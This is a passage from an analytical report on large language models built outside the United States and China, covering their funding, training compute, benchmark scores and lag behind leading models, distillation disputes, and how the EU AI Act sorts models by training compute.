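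Mistral opened a public preview on 6 October and published the weights at the end of the month, after three more weeks of reinforcement learning. The model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming work in a command window, rose from 28% to 41% without any extra parameters. Its overall improvement in coding is less clear. On an index that averages Terminal-Bench with two other coding tests, Mistral reported 49.8% for the preview but 48% for the released version. If the index still weights the three tests equally, the other two scores must have fallen by about nine points on average. Either the model got worse at those tests or the testers measured the two versions differently.

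A compressed version of Large 4 runs on four B200 chips, according to Stanciuc, so a bank or ministry could run it on half of a standard server. Large 3 came with the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, but Franzen reported before Large 4's release that Mistral expected to use its own licence. Customers therefore can't assume that they have the same rights with Large 4.

In September 2026 Mistral raised three billion euros at a valuation of more than 21 billion, in exchange for about a seventh of the company. Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* calls it the largest equity round ever completed by a European technology company. It is about 27 times the equity raised in Aleph Alpha's 2023 round. Samsung led the round, and one of the two co-leaders was the Scaleup Europe Fund, which has about five billion euros. *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation* (Stanciuc,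 2026) explains that the European Commission set up the fund so that large European technology companies would not have to raise money abroad.

Mistral has investors from outside Europe, including Samsung, Nvidia, the American venture capital firm a16z and funds managed by BlackRock, as well as European ones such as the state of Luxembourg and the French public investment bank Bpifrance. The company defines sovereignty as customers' control over their data, models and computing, which does not require European shareholders. Its catalogue also lists two models from the Chinese developer Z.ai alongside its own.

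Much of Mistral's money is going into data centres. Laurent (2026) reports in *Mistral réunit 722 millions d'euros pour financer l'achat de 13 800 GPU* that the company borrowed 830 million dollars in March 2026 to buy 13,800 Nvidia chips. That is about 60,000 dollars per chip, for several times as many chips as Large 4 needed. Mistral aims for up to one gigawatt of capacity across Europe by 2030, which would power about 460,000 B200s at 2.2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling. At about 100,000 euros per chip, the price of Deutsche Telekom's Munich data centre, the whole programme would cost some 46 billion euros, or 15 times what Mistral raised in September.

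*Mistral pre-sells 1GW of compute it has not built yet* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes how Mistral sells future capacity as "European Compute Units", which customers commit to buying for around five years with no early exit. Mistral can show these commitments to lenders, while the customers take the risk that the data centres are late. The five main buyers are the chip-equipment maker ASML, the travel technology company Amadeus, the consultancy Capgemini, the shipping group CMA CGM, and Caisse des Dépôts, a French state financial institution.

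Stanciuc points out that ASML is also a major shareholder, so its order is weaker evidence of demand than an outsider's would be. Caisse des Dépôts has a similar double role because it owns about half of Bpifrance. Telecompaper's *Microsoft cements AI infrastructure alliance with Mistral in multibillion-dollar deal* reports that Microsoft has made a large commitment to AI computing in Europe that will support Mistral's expansion. Microsoft will also offer Mistral's models to its customers, some of whom will be able to run them on systems with no outside connection.

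### Cohere

Aidan Gomez, one of the Google researchers who published the transformer in 2017, is chief executive of Cohere, which is due to merge with Aleph Alpha. Cohere's earlier large models were dense, including Command R+ (2024), with 104 billion parameters, and Command A (2025), with 111 billion. Command A+, from May 2026, is the company's first mixture of experts. It has almost twice as many parameters as Command A but uses less than a quarter as many for each token, so it costs much less to run when many people use it.

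Cohere calls it the last model of the Command A family. It works in 48 languages, more than twice as many as before, including all the official EU languages. Cohere (2026) published several compressed versions with almost no loss of quality. At four bits per parameter, the model takes up about 109 gigabytes and fits on one B200 GPU.

Cohere had published the weights of its earlier Command models for non-commercial use only. VentureBeat, an American technology site, noted that Command A+ was the company's first model under the Apache 2.0 licence. Governments and companies therefore have the same rights to it as to Kolibri.

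Cohere (2026) enters "N/A" under "Model dependencies" in the model's documentation, where developers name any models they built upon. This is good evidence that Cohere did not start from someone else's weights, though it is the company's own statement. It does not show whether other models generated some of the training text, as they did for Kolibri.

Canada's government promised Cohere up to 240 million Canadian dollars in December 2024, about 170 million US dollars at the time, to buy computing power in a new Canadian data centre. The American company CoreWeave was to run the site. At four US dollars per chip-hour, the full amount would pay for more than 40 million chip-hours. If Cohere had trained Command A+ on 20 trillion tokens, with chips running at a quarter of their peak speed, the main run would have taken about 1.5 million B200 chip-hours. Canada's support is large enough for years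 of experiments and several generations of models, unlike Soofi's grant or EUROPA's prize.

### South Korea's competition for a national model

South Korea's science ministry runs a contest that eliminates teams every six months. In August 2025 it chose five teams from 15 applicants, led by SK Telecom, LG AI Research, Upstage, Naver Cloud and the game company NC's AI subsidiary. The government pledged about 530 billion won ($390 million) and provides chips, data and help with hiring. It wants models that perform at least 95% as well as the world's latest ones, and plans to have two teams left in 2027.

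Unlike the EU's Frontier AI Grand Challenge, the Korean contest defines its goal by performance and sets no minimum model size. The target rises whenever the leading laboratories release a better model. Regular elimination lets the government stop funding a weak team after half a year. But evaluations every six months also give teams more reason to work on whatever raises their next scores than to try a method that may take two years.

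In the first evaluation, in January 2026, tests counted for 40 points, experts' judgement for 35 and users' judgement for 25. LG's K-EXAONE came first in all three categories, although it has less than half as many parameters as SK Telecom's A.X K1 and LG used about three-quarters as much training compute. LG's years of experience with earlier EXAONE models may have mattered more than model size or compute.

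The contest requires teams to develop their models "from scratch", and a dispute over what that means broke out just before the evaluation. On 1 January Ko Seok-hyeon, head of the Korean start-up Sionic AI, claimed that Upstage had derived Solar Open from GLM-4.5-Air, a Chinese model from Z.ai. He had compared the two models' normalisation weights, which keep the numbers flowing through each layer at a steady scale, and found a cosine similarity of about 0.99. Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction, with a maximum of 1.

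That sounds like proof of copying, but unrelated models can produce the same result. Normalisation weights usually start at 1 and stay positive, so any two such lists point in roughly the same direction. If the numbers in both lists vary independently around their average, with a typical deviation of *s* times that average, then:

cosine similarity ≈ 1 / (1 + *s*²)

With a typical deviation of 10%, *s* is 0.1 and the similarity is 1 / 1.01, or 0.99. A better test subtracts each list's average and checks whether the remaining deviations match. For independent lists, the result is close to zero.

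Upstage held a public session the next day and showed its training records and saved versions of the model from different stages. Such records are much stronger evidence than a comparison of finished weights, because a model that starts from random numbers makes very large prediction errors at first, while one that starts from a trained model does not. Ko apologised on 3 January.

Naver's entry used an image encoder, the part that turns pictures into numbers for the language model, with weights almost identical to those in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Naver did not deny this, but called it a practical choice of a standard component and said it had developed the core of the model itself. Critics also pointed out that the design of SK Telecom's model closely resembled that of DeepSeek's V3, though SK Telecom had trained its own weights.

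The ministry allowed teams to use published designs but required them, at a minimum, to reset the weights and train them themselves. Naver's total score was high enough for the next round, but the ministry disqualified it because of the encoder. NC's team was eliminated because its score was too low. Soofi S would have met the ministry's requirement, because its developers copied Nvidia's design but trained new weights.

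The ministry's rule is clear and easy to check, but it measures independence only in a narrow sense. Naver could have replaced the encoder later at modest cost, and Alibaba could not have withdrawn it. A model trained largely on text from a foreign chatbot could satisfy the rule while copying much more of that chatbot's behaviour. The rule makes more sense as a test of skill, because a government that wants Korean teams to be able to build every part themselves has to see them do so.

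The ministry then offered an extra place, which Naver and NC did not want. In February 2026, the ministry gave it to Motif Technologies, a small Korean developer, so four teams were preparing for the next evaluation, planned for that August.

### Japan and India

Japan's National Institute of Informatics, a public research institute, trained the 172-billion-parameter LLM-jp-3 from scratch with government support for the computing. The institute used 2.1 trillion training tokens, about 12 per parameter, which is below the usual recommendation and far below what Korean and Chinese developers use. Its main aim was research, and it has published much of its data and code for others to study.

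Rakuten, an online retailer, presented Rakuten AI 3.0 as Japan's largest high-performance model. When the company published the weights in March 2026, readers found that the configuration file identified the design as DeepSeek V3. Rakuten had adapted the Chinese model for Japanese rather than training its own, so Rakuten AI 3.0 would have failed the Korean test. Adapting a model is a sensible way to get a good Japanese one cheaply, since it takes a small fraction of the compute needed for training. But Rakuten had not named DeepSeek in its announcement, and the model had received support from a government programme for developing AI in Japan.

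The newspaper Yomiuri reported in December 2025 that the Japanese government planned to provide about one trillion yen, or more than six billion dollars, over five years for a new company to develop a domestic model with a trillion parameters. SoftBank and the Tokyo start-up Preferred Networks were among the expected participants. The reported goal is again a parameter count, although Rakuten had already reached 700 billion parameters by adapting a model that anyone could download.

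India's Sarvam AI moved from adapting models to training its own. In May 2025 it released Sarvam-M, a small Mistral model adapted to Indian languages, and critics asked why a start-up chosen to build a national model was relying on a French one. In February 2026, at the AI summit in New Delhi, it presented Sarvam-105B, a model trained from scratch that covers 22 Indian languages.

The government's IndiaAI Mission had promised Sarvam 4,096 Nvidia H100 chips for six months. Running at a quarter of their peak speed, the chips could complete the main training run for Sarvam-105B in about a twentieth of that time. Unless the chips arrived late, the company had plenty of computing power for experiments and other models, and could have trained on far more text. But good text is scarce in many Indian languages. Standard tokenizers also split text in Indian scripts into many more pieces than English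 text, so Sarvam built its own tokenizer, as Aleph Alpha did for German.

### The United Arab Emirates, Russia and Israel

Abu Dhabi's government-funded Technology Innovation Institute released Falcon 180B in September 2023. It was then the largest openly available model of its quality. The institute trained it on up to 4,096 Nvidia A100 chips rented from Amazon's cloud service, but it kept the finished weights and no longer needed Amazon to run the model.

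The institute's next generations of Falcon were far smaller, with at most 34 billion parameters. Another Abu Dhabi institution, the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, adapted an existing model before training its own from scratch, as Sarvam had. Its reasoning model K2 Think, from September 2025, was adapted from Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. The university then trained a 70-billion-parameter model from scratch on about 12 trillion tokens and used it for the second version of K2 Think. By the usual rule, training this model took 5 × 10^24 FLOP, more than Falcon 180B, which had over twice as many parameters.

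The Russian internet company Yandex published YaLM, an open 100-billion-parameter model, in June 2022. Sber, the country's largest bank, which is majority state-owned, now has a much larger model called GigaChat 3 Ultra. It uses the main features of DeepSeek V3's design, but Sber says it trained the weights from scratch on its own data. Chinese open models give Russian developers free access to designs, but American export controls bar Nvidia from selling advanced AI chips to Russia. Russian developers therefore have to rely on older stocks, indirect imports or foreign data centres, and would find it harder than French or Korean developers to train a new model every year.

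Israel's AI21 Labs was one of the first developers outside the United States and China to build a model of this size. It released the 178-billion-parameter Jurassic-1 in 2021, without support from a government programme. Its later Jamba models combine ordinary attention with Mamba, a design that keeps a fixed-size summary of the earlier text instead of looking back at every token. This saves memory on long documents, which Aleph Alpha tried to do in a different way with Kolibri. Jamba Large uses 94 billion parameters for each token, far more than any other mixture of experts in the table, so it is expensive to run for its size. AI21 has since put more effort into small models, including one with three billion parameters that runs on a laptop.

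### Apertus

Apertus, whose name is Latin for "open", is the most fully documented model in the table. Two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, built it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre and released it in September 2025 in 8 and 70 billion parameter versions. They published the weights, the training code, saved versions from different stages of training, and the means to reconstruct the training data. Other researchers can check what went into the model, which they can't do for Large 4 or Command A+.

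The developers trained Apertus on up to 4,096 Nvidia chips in Alps, a public supercomputer in Lugano. About 40% of the text was in languages other than English, and the data covered more than a thousand languages, including Swiss German and Romansh. There was very little text in most of those languages, so the total reflects the breadth of the collection more than how well Apertus writes in each of them.

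Many websites began to refuse AI crawlers only after older collections had copied their pages. To respect the owners' wishes, the Swiss team applied the refusals it found in early 2025 to those older collections too, and removed the pages. To stop the model from memorising long passages, the team used a method called Goldfish loss, which leaves about one token in fifty out of the error calculation. The model never learns to predict those tokens in that passage, so it is likely to make mistakes when reproducing the text word for word.

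Apertus excluded web pages whose owners refused to have them used for training, so it had less training text than competitors that ignored such refusals. In the Soofi consortium's tests, it scored well below Qwen3.5 and Gemma 3. The missing pages alone can't explain the gap, since Soofi S also used licensed or open data and did better than Apertus with a fraction of the compute. However, Soofi S came later and benefited from Nvidia's carefully selected datasets. Apertus may still be the better choice for a hospital or court that needs to know what its model was trained on. Its weaknesses are also useful to researchers, who can trace them to the data.

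### Common features and differences

Almost all of these developers have backing from a state or a large industrial company. The main exception, AI21, has turned towards smaller models. A developer outside the United States and China can pay for one training run with venture capital, but selling access to the model rarely brings in enough to pay for the next. Sponsors usually want more than a financial return. Samsung and ASML supply the chip industry, the Korean and Indian governments want domestic expertise, and SK Telecom belongs to the same group as SK Hynix, which makes memory for Nvidia's chips.

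Nearly all the developers train on Nvidia chips. SK Telecom's team includes the Korean chip designer Rebellions, but Rebellions' chips are for running models rather than training the largest ones. South Korea's memory chips give it some bargaining power with Nvidia, and ASML's machines do the same for Europe.

Open weights suit developers with few users and little computing capacity, because customers can run the models on their own chips. A bank or ministry that distrusts a small foreign supplier also takes less risk if it can keep a copy of the model. Developers emphasize local languages and regulated industries because customers such as a Korean insurer or an Indian public authority may prefer a weaker model that handles their language and documents well and runs on their own premises. The language advantage lasts only as long as the leading models perform poorly in those languages, and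 they have become much better at widely spoken ones such as German, Japanese and Korean.

The projects differ most in how long their funding lasts. Mistral replaced its largest model within a year, is buying thousands of chips, and told Franzen that even larger models would follow. Cohere has funding for years of computing, and the Korean teams have funding as long as they pass the evaluations. The institute's next generations of Falcon included no model as large as Falcon 180B, and Luminous-World never appeared.

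## How close these models come to the best, and how they keep up

Mistral Large 4 is probably the strongest model from outside the United States and China, and it came out roughly a year after the first American models of similar ability. Cohere's Command A+ and SK Telecom's newest model are further behind. These comparisons are based on two indices, each of which combines many tests into one score. Both are less reliable for these models than for the leading ones.

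### How the indices work

A single test is useful for only a few years, because it is too hard for early models and too easy for later ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets round this by combining 41 tests, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. It uses item response theory, a method from education for comparing students who sat different exams. Every model has an ability *C*, and every test has a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*:

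expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose ability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%. The test's slope determines how quickly the score rises with ability. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two tests of equal difficulty, ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. To raise its score from 20% to 80%, a model needs to gain about 13 points of ability for ARC-AGI and about 35 for WeirdML.

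Epoch estimates all these values together from the known test results, then sets the scale by fixing Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. It leaves out models with fewer than four scores between 10% and 90%, because scores near 0% or 100% reveal little about a model's ability. Epoch's staff also say they test frontier models first, so they have fewer results for smaller ones.

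The testing firm Artificial Analysis uses a simpler method, described in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. It runs nine tests itself and takes a weighted average, with knowledge work, coding, science and general ability each counting for a quarter. In one of the most heavily weighted tests, models work on simulated business projects that last several weeks and involve thousands of files. The tests are mainly in English, so the average doesn't measure how well a model writes German or Korean.

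Artificial Analysis often changes the tests in its index, which can change a model's score substantially. Command A+ scored 37 in May 2026 (Artificial Analysis, *Cohere launches open weights model Command A+*, 2026) and now scores 6, while GPT-6 Astra rose from 53 in September to 57. Scores are therefore comparable only within one version of the index, as the machine-learning writer Raschka (2026) also warns.

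### Scores in November 2026

The scores below come from version 5.0 of the index, as shown on Artificial Analysis' pages on *GPT-6 Astra*, *Mistral*, *Qwen3.8 27B*, *A.X-K2* and *Command A+*.

| Model | Country | Total / active parameters | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | United States | undisclosed | 57 |
| Mistral Large 4 | France | 1.05 trillion / 49 billion | 26 |
| Qwen3.8 27B (Alibaba) | China | 27 billion, dense | 20 |
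| A.X-K2 (SK Telecom) | South Korea | 692 billion / 33 billion | 9 |
| Command A+ (Cohere) | Canada | 218 billion / 25 billion | 6 |
| Mistral Small 4 | France | 119 billion / 6.5 billion | 4 |

OpenAI has since replaced GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra, so the gap to the best model is larger than the table shows. Large 4 scores slightly above the median of 23 for open-weight models with more than 150 billion parameters, but below the leading Chinese ones, one of which scores 32 in Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3 (Max) vs. Kimi K3 (Max)*. Kolibri would probably score below 20, since it did worse than Qwen3.8 27B in Aleph Alpha's own tests.

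In January 2026, LG's K-EXAONE scored 32 on the version of Artificial Analysis' index then in use and ranked seventh among open-weight models, The Korea Times (2026) reported. The rest of the top ten came from China and the United States. LG said it had used only about half of its available training data. Artificial Analysis' *K-EXAONE* gives the model an estimated score of 14 on a later version of the index.

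The gap to the leaders also depends on the task. Large 4 scores 40.6 out of 100 on knowledge work but 13.0 on science, by Raschka's calculation. The Chinese model GLM-5.3 completes 62% of the work in a test of office automation, close to GPT-6 Astra's 69%. On a test of programming in a command window, it scores 42%, against Astra's 59% in Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026).

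Scores as low as Command A+'s are hard to interpret. In May the model avoided wrong answers better than any other on AA-Omniscience, the test of factual knowledge. It got 9% of the questions right and about 13% wrong, and declined to answer the rest. If those rates still hold, this test accounts for about five of the model's six points, and the other eight tests together add about one. Those eight are so hard for Command A+ that they barely distinguish it from a much weaker model.

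### From points to months

Epoch AI found in September 2026 that the best ECI score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so dividing a gap in points by 14 gives a rough lag in years. Another way to estimate the lag is to look up when an American model first reached the follower's score. The table gives both estimates for four Chinese models, using scores that Epoch published in June.

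| Model and release (2026) | ECI | Best score at the time | Months behind, by the trend | Months behind, by date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6, 20 April | 151.4 | 157.9 | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 24 April | 149.7 | 161.3 | 10 | 8½ |
| Qwen3.7-Max, 19 May | 153.2 | 161.3 | 7 | 6 |
| GLM-5.2, 16 June | 152.7 | 161.3 | 7 | 7 |

DeepSeek put V4-Pro three to six months behind on reasoning tests. On Epoch's wider set of tests it was more like eight to ten.

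Command A+'s lag can only be estimated by comparing it with another model. In May, Artificial Analysis ranked Command A+ level with Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, which has an ECI of 142.9. That would put it about 16 months behind the best models by the trend, and at least 13 months behind by date, since OpenAI's o3 had passed that score by April 2025.

The estimate for Mistral Large 4 is less certain. In August, Willison (2026) noted in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* that the small Qwen model was one point behind GLM-5.2. Large 4 now scores higher than Qwen3.8 27B, so its ECI may be around 153, like GLM-5.2's. But the Qwen model may have done unusually well on the August tests, in which case 153 is too high.

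If Large 4's score of 153 is right, it was 14 months behind the record, GPT-6 Astra's 169, when Mistral published its weights at the end of October. On 9 November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which set a new record of 174, according to *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November. The same calculation now gives a lag of 18 months, although Large 4 has not changed. Counting from November 2025, when Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 153, the lag is about a year.

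The trend exaggerates the lag because progress has sped up. The record rose by almost 13 points between late April and early November 2026, a rate of about 23 points a year. Dates are a better guide, but they also depend on uncertain scores. Epoch's 90% interval for GLM-5.2 runs from 149.0 to 159.7, which equals nine months of progress at the old rate. The evidence therefore supports only rough estimates of the lag, about half a year for the best Chinese models and about a year for Mistral.

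### Larger models that are no better

SK Telecom released A.X-K2 and Alibaba released Qwen3.8 27B in August 2026. A.X-K2 has 26 times as many parameters and uses slightly more of them for each token, but scores 9 on the index, compared with Qwen's 20. In June, Cohere's North Mini Code, which has 30 billion parameters, scored 27.6 on the version of the index used then. Mistral Small 4, which has four times as many parameters, scored 27.8, according to Artificial Analysis' *Cohere just released North Mini Code* (2026). Cohere had optimised its model for coding, which makes up part of the index.

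Raschka points out that such differences can't be attributed to a particular design choice, because training data, later training and the amount of reasoning all affect the result. Still, they show that these factors can matter more than model size.

A small model can cost more per task than a larger one. Qwen3.8 27B costs 3.53 dollars per task on the index and takes 29 minutes, while the larger Mistral Large 4 costs 2.06 dollars and takes 20 minutes.

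### How many models pass 10^25 FLOP

Laws and researchers usually count large models by training compute. In June 2025 Epoch AI knew of more than 30 models that had probably taken over 10^25 FLOP to train. Most came from American companies and some from Chinese ones, but the list also included Mistral Large 2, from France.

Newer counts are less certain because the leading companies no longer publish their compute figures. In its June 2026 table, Epoch puts GPT-5 at 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, xAI's Grok 4 at 5 × 10^26 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max at 1.5 × 10^25, but labels all three estimates speculative. Outside the United States and China, Mistral Large 4 may be above the line, and Domyn's Colosseum is above it if the model is dense. All the other models with compute estimates in the country comparison above fall below the line.

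Some models fall just short of 10^25 FLOP. Epoch puts DeepSeek's V4-Pro at 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, 3% below that threshold, but this figure excludes post-training. If post-training added 10%, as DeepSeek reported for V3.2, the total would be above 10^25 FLOP.

Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) that 103 to 306 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 would exceed 10^26. They expected each year to add more than the last. The growth is plausible now that many companies could afford to rent the chips for a run of that size. Kumar and Manning also counted models within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, and forecast an almost constant 14 to 16 new ones a year. On this forecast, many more developers will pass a fixed threshold without getting closer to the largest runs.

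### Published methods and falling costs

Followers catch up partly because the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling. Researchers publish better designs and training methods that anyone can use. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the ECI, found a rate consistent with earlier work.

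Epoch's newer figures suggest that followers have saved more compute than this. V4-Pro matched GPT-5's score eight and a half months later with about a seventh of the estimated compute. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, released in July 2025, also used about a seventh of the compute of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released five months earlier, and scored three points higher. If the compute needed had halved every eight months, the saving would have been only about half in either case.

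Better methods may have spread faster than the 2024 estimate implies, or the American compute figures could be too high. The Chinese developers may also have trained on the outputs of other models, which would have reduced the compute they needed. Two pairs of models are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

Copying a published design isn't enough to keep up with the best models. SK Telecom's A.X K1 closely followed the design of DeepSeek's V3, and its larger successor still scores 9. The data and the later training stages are harder to copy, and companies publish less about them.

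### Starting from open weights

A developer can skip most of the work by downloading a finished model and training it further, as Rakuten did with DeepSeek V3. By the usual rule for estimating training compute, adapting V4-Pro with 100 billion tokens of German text would take 2.9 × 10^22 FLOP, about 0.3% of the compute for its original training. At Kolibri's efficiency, this would need 28,000 B200 chip-hours, which would cost about $110,000 to rent. Holding the model's 1.6 trillion parameters and the values used to adjust them would take more than 140 B200s, and that many chips would finish the job in about eight days.

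This is by far the cheapest way to reach a high score, and it puts the company roughly a few months behind the best Chinese developers. Artificial Analysis (2026) rated three Chinese open-weight models in April as comparable to leading closed ones, at between half and one-sixth of the price. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and Tencent's Hy4, also Chinese, are the top two large open-weight models on its newer Progress Index, according to its *大規模オープンウェイトAIモデルの比較(>150B)*.

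A company that builds on a downloaded model is limited to the quality of the best one available, plus whatever its own training adds. It also depends on others to keep publishing new models. Reusing old weights in a new design saves much less. The Korean start-up Upstage built its 250-billion-parameter Solar Open2 from its own 102-billion-parameter model, but only 2.3% of the weights carried over to the new design, according to Hugging Face's *Solar Open2 250B*.

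### Distillation

A developer that distils an open-weight model can copy both its answers and the probabilities it assigns to every possible next token, which contain more information than the chosen token alone. A customer of a closed model usually sees only the text, and often just a summary of the model's reasoning.

An experiment in the *DeepSeek-R1* report (2025) shows how well distillation can work. DeepSeek trained one copy of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model by large-scale reinforcement learning, and it scored 47.0% on AIME 2024, the American school mathematics competition. Another copy, trained on about 800,000 examples that DeepSeek had prepared largely with its much bigger R1 model, scored 72.6%. For a small model, learning from a stronger one worked much better than learning by trial and error, and took less computing. DeepSeek was distilling its own model, though, so it had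 to build R1 first.

Distillation passes on knowledge less well. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues trained open models on ChatGPT's answers. People rated the models' output highly, but in more careful tests the models improved little on tasks that the copied answers didn't cover. They had mostly picked up ChatGPT's style. Later developers have used much better examples, including long chains of reasoning, but a student model still learns most about the subjects its examples cover.

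The dispute over Chinese companies is about distillation without permission. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competitors, though distillation is common and not in itself illegal. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. On 8 September three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

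Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the United States in July. In November, Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* quoted an unnamed American official as saying that the US government sees distillation as the main reason for the narrowing gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one of several factors.

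The known amounts fit the second view better. If each of the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's accusation contained 2,000 tokens, the total would be 32 billion, about a thousandth of the text used to train V4-Pro. Anthropic attributed only about 150,000 of the exchanges to DeepSeek. These amounts are far too small to replace the main phase of training or to explain DeepSeek's more efficient designs, which other developers have examined and adopted. But 800,000 examples were enough to greatly improve a small model in DeepSeek's own experiment, so 16 million could have helped a great deal with reasoning and coding. Anthropic could also count only the exchanges it detected with its own models.

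European developers distil too, mostly from models whose licences allow it, as Aleph Alpha did with Gemma 4. A company that distils from a Chinese open-weight model may be learning indirectly from Claude or ChatGPT.

### What a firm with few chips can expect

A firm with few chips can match last year's ability with little compute, but it is unlikely to match this year's. A firm that can train with 10^25 FLOP has a fiftieth of the compute in Epoch's speculative estimate for Grok 4. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, that firm will reach Grok 4's level almost four years after xAI did. At the faster rate implied by V4-Pro and GPT-5, it will take about a year and a half. The best followers are less than two years behind, which suggests that they benefit from open weights, distillation or faster-improving methods as well as the slower trend.

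None of these routes gives a follower what the leaders have only just worked out, because new methods take time to become public and a developer can distil a model only after its release. The leaders don't stay ahead of each other for long. GPT-4 topped the ECI for about a year after its release in 2023, but no model since has held first place for much more than three months. The companies that take turns in first place have enough chips to try many ideas at once. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) reported that six companies had models above 50 on the Artificial Analysis index in July 2026, four of them American and two Chinese.

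Models as capable as last year's best are good enough for many jobs, such as summarising documents or answering questions from a public authority's own files. But they are hard to sell, because the leading companies also offer models at that level at low prices. When GLM-5.2 came out in June, it was the cheapest model with its score, at 32 cents per task. A month later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna matched the score for 21 cents. A firm such as Cohere or Aleph Alpha can hardly beat companies that large on price, so it depends on customers who care more about language or control.

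## How laws sort models by training compute

The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Training Kolibri took about a twentieth of that, and most large models from Europe, Canada and Asia also seem to be below the threshold, including some with more than 400 billion parameters. Their developers have to document their models and respect copyright, but the act does not normally require them to test for dangerous abilities. California, New York and South Korea set their thresholds ten times higher, and no developer outside the United States and China is known to have reached them.

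### Which models the EU rules cover

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models apply to any developer that offers such a model in the EU, wherever it is based (Article 2, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Offering the weights for download counts, so a Korean company that publishes an open-weight model for European users must also comply with them.

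The act defines a general-purpose model by the range of tasks it can do, which is hard to measure, so the Commission's guidelines add a compute threshold. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The Commission says this much compute is typical of a model with one billion parameters and a large dataset. By the rule of six operations per active parameter per token, a model that small would need about 17 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, so most models just above it are somewhat larger. Aleph Alpha's Luminous-Supreme, at about 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP, would already have exceeded it in early 2023.

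The compute threshold is only a guide. A model above it may not count if it can do only a narrow task, and a versatile model below it may still count. The guidelines are not legally binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the act means, but the Commission enforces the act according to its own interpretation.

The developer of a general-purpose model has to keep technical documentation for the authorities, including the compute and energy used in training. It also has to explain the model's abilities and limits to companies that build products on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. A developer from outside the EU needs a representative there. These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market by then.

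Developers of open-source models do not have to provide the documentation or appoint a representative, but they still need a copyright policy and a training summary. To qualify, they must let anyone use, change and share the model for free, and publish its weights, architecture and instructions for use. Kolibri appears to meet these conditions, because Aleph Alpha released it under Apache 2.0 and the exemption does not require developers to publish the training code. The company's earlier Pharia models would not have qualified, because their licence ruled out commercial use. The exemption does not apply to systemic-risk models.

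### When the stricter rules apply

The EU AI Act defines a systemic-risk model as one whose abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A parameter count or a short test can't establish this, so the act presumes it for any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. A developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that a model will reach it. Since companies usually plan their compute before a large run, they may have to report a model before training it.

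The developer can argue in its notification that the model is an exception. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties end when it informs the developer. Otherwise, they apply from the moment the model reached the threshold, so contesting the classification doesn't delay them. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) interprets the act as requiring both high-impact capabilities and an actual systemic risk as the act defines it. Under that interpretation, a developer could concede that its model is very capable and still qualify for the exception by showing that the model could not cause large-scale harm.

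The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the act's Scientific Panel of independent experts. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues for designating ESM3, a protein-design model that took about 10^24 FLOP to train. It argues that a model's inputs and outputs can matter more than its compute, because a model that works with proteins may be dangerous in ways that a larger chatbot is not. The act's criteria for designation, in Annex XIII, also include the number of parameters, the data, test results and the number of users, so parameter count can influence a decision but does not automatically trigger designation. The Commission does not appear to have designated any model this way yet.

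A systemic-risk model brings four further duties:

- The developer has to evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it do harm.
- It has to assess and reduce systemic risks, including any that arise during development.
- It has to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the Commission's department for enforcing these rules, without undue delay.
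- It has to protect the weights and the computers that hold them against theft and attack.

### Who is responsible for a modified model

A company that adapts another developer's model becomes responsible for it only if the change uses more than a third as much compute as the original training. Even then, the company usually has to document only its own changes and new data.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro took about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so a company can use up to about 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP to adapt it without becoming its provider under the act. Training it further on 100 billion tokens of German text, as in the earlier example, would take less than a hundredth of that. The company would need about 11 trillion tokens to reach the limit, so hardly anyone who adapts a large open-weight model will become its provider.

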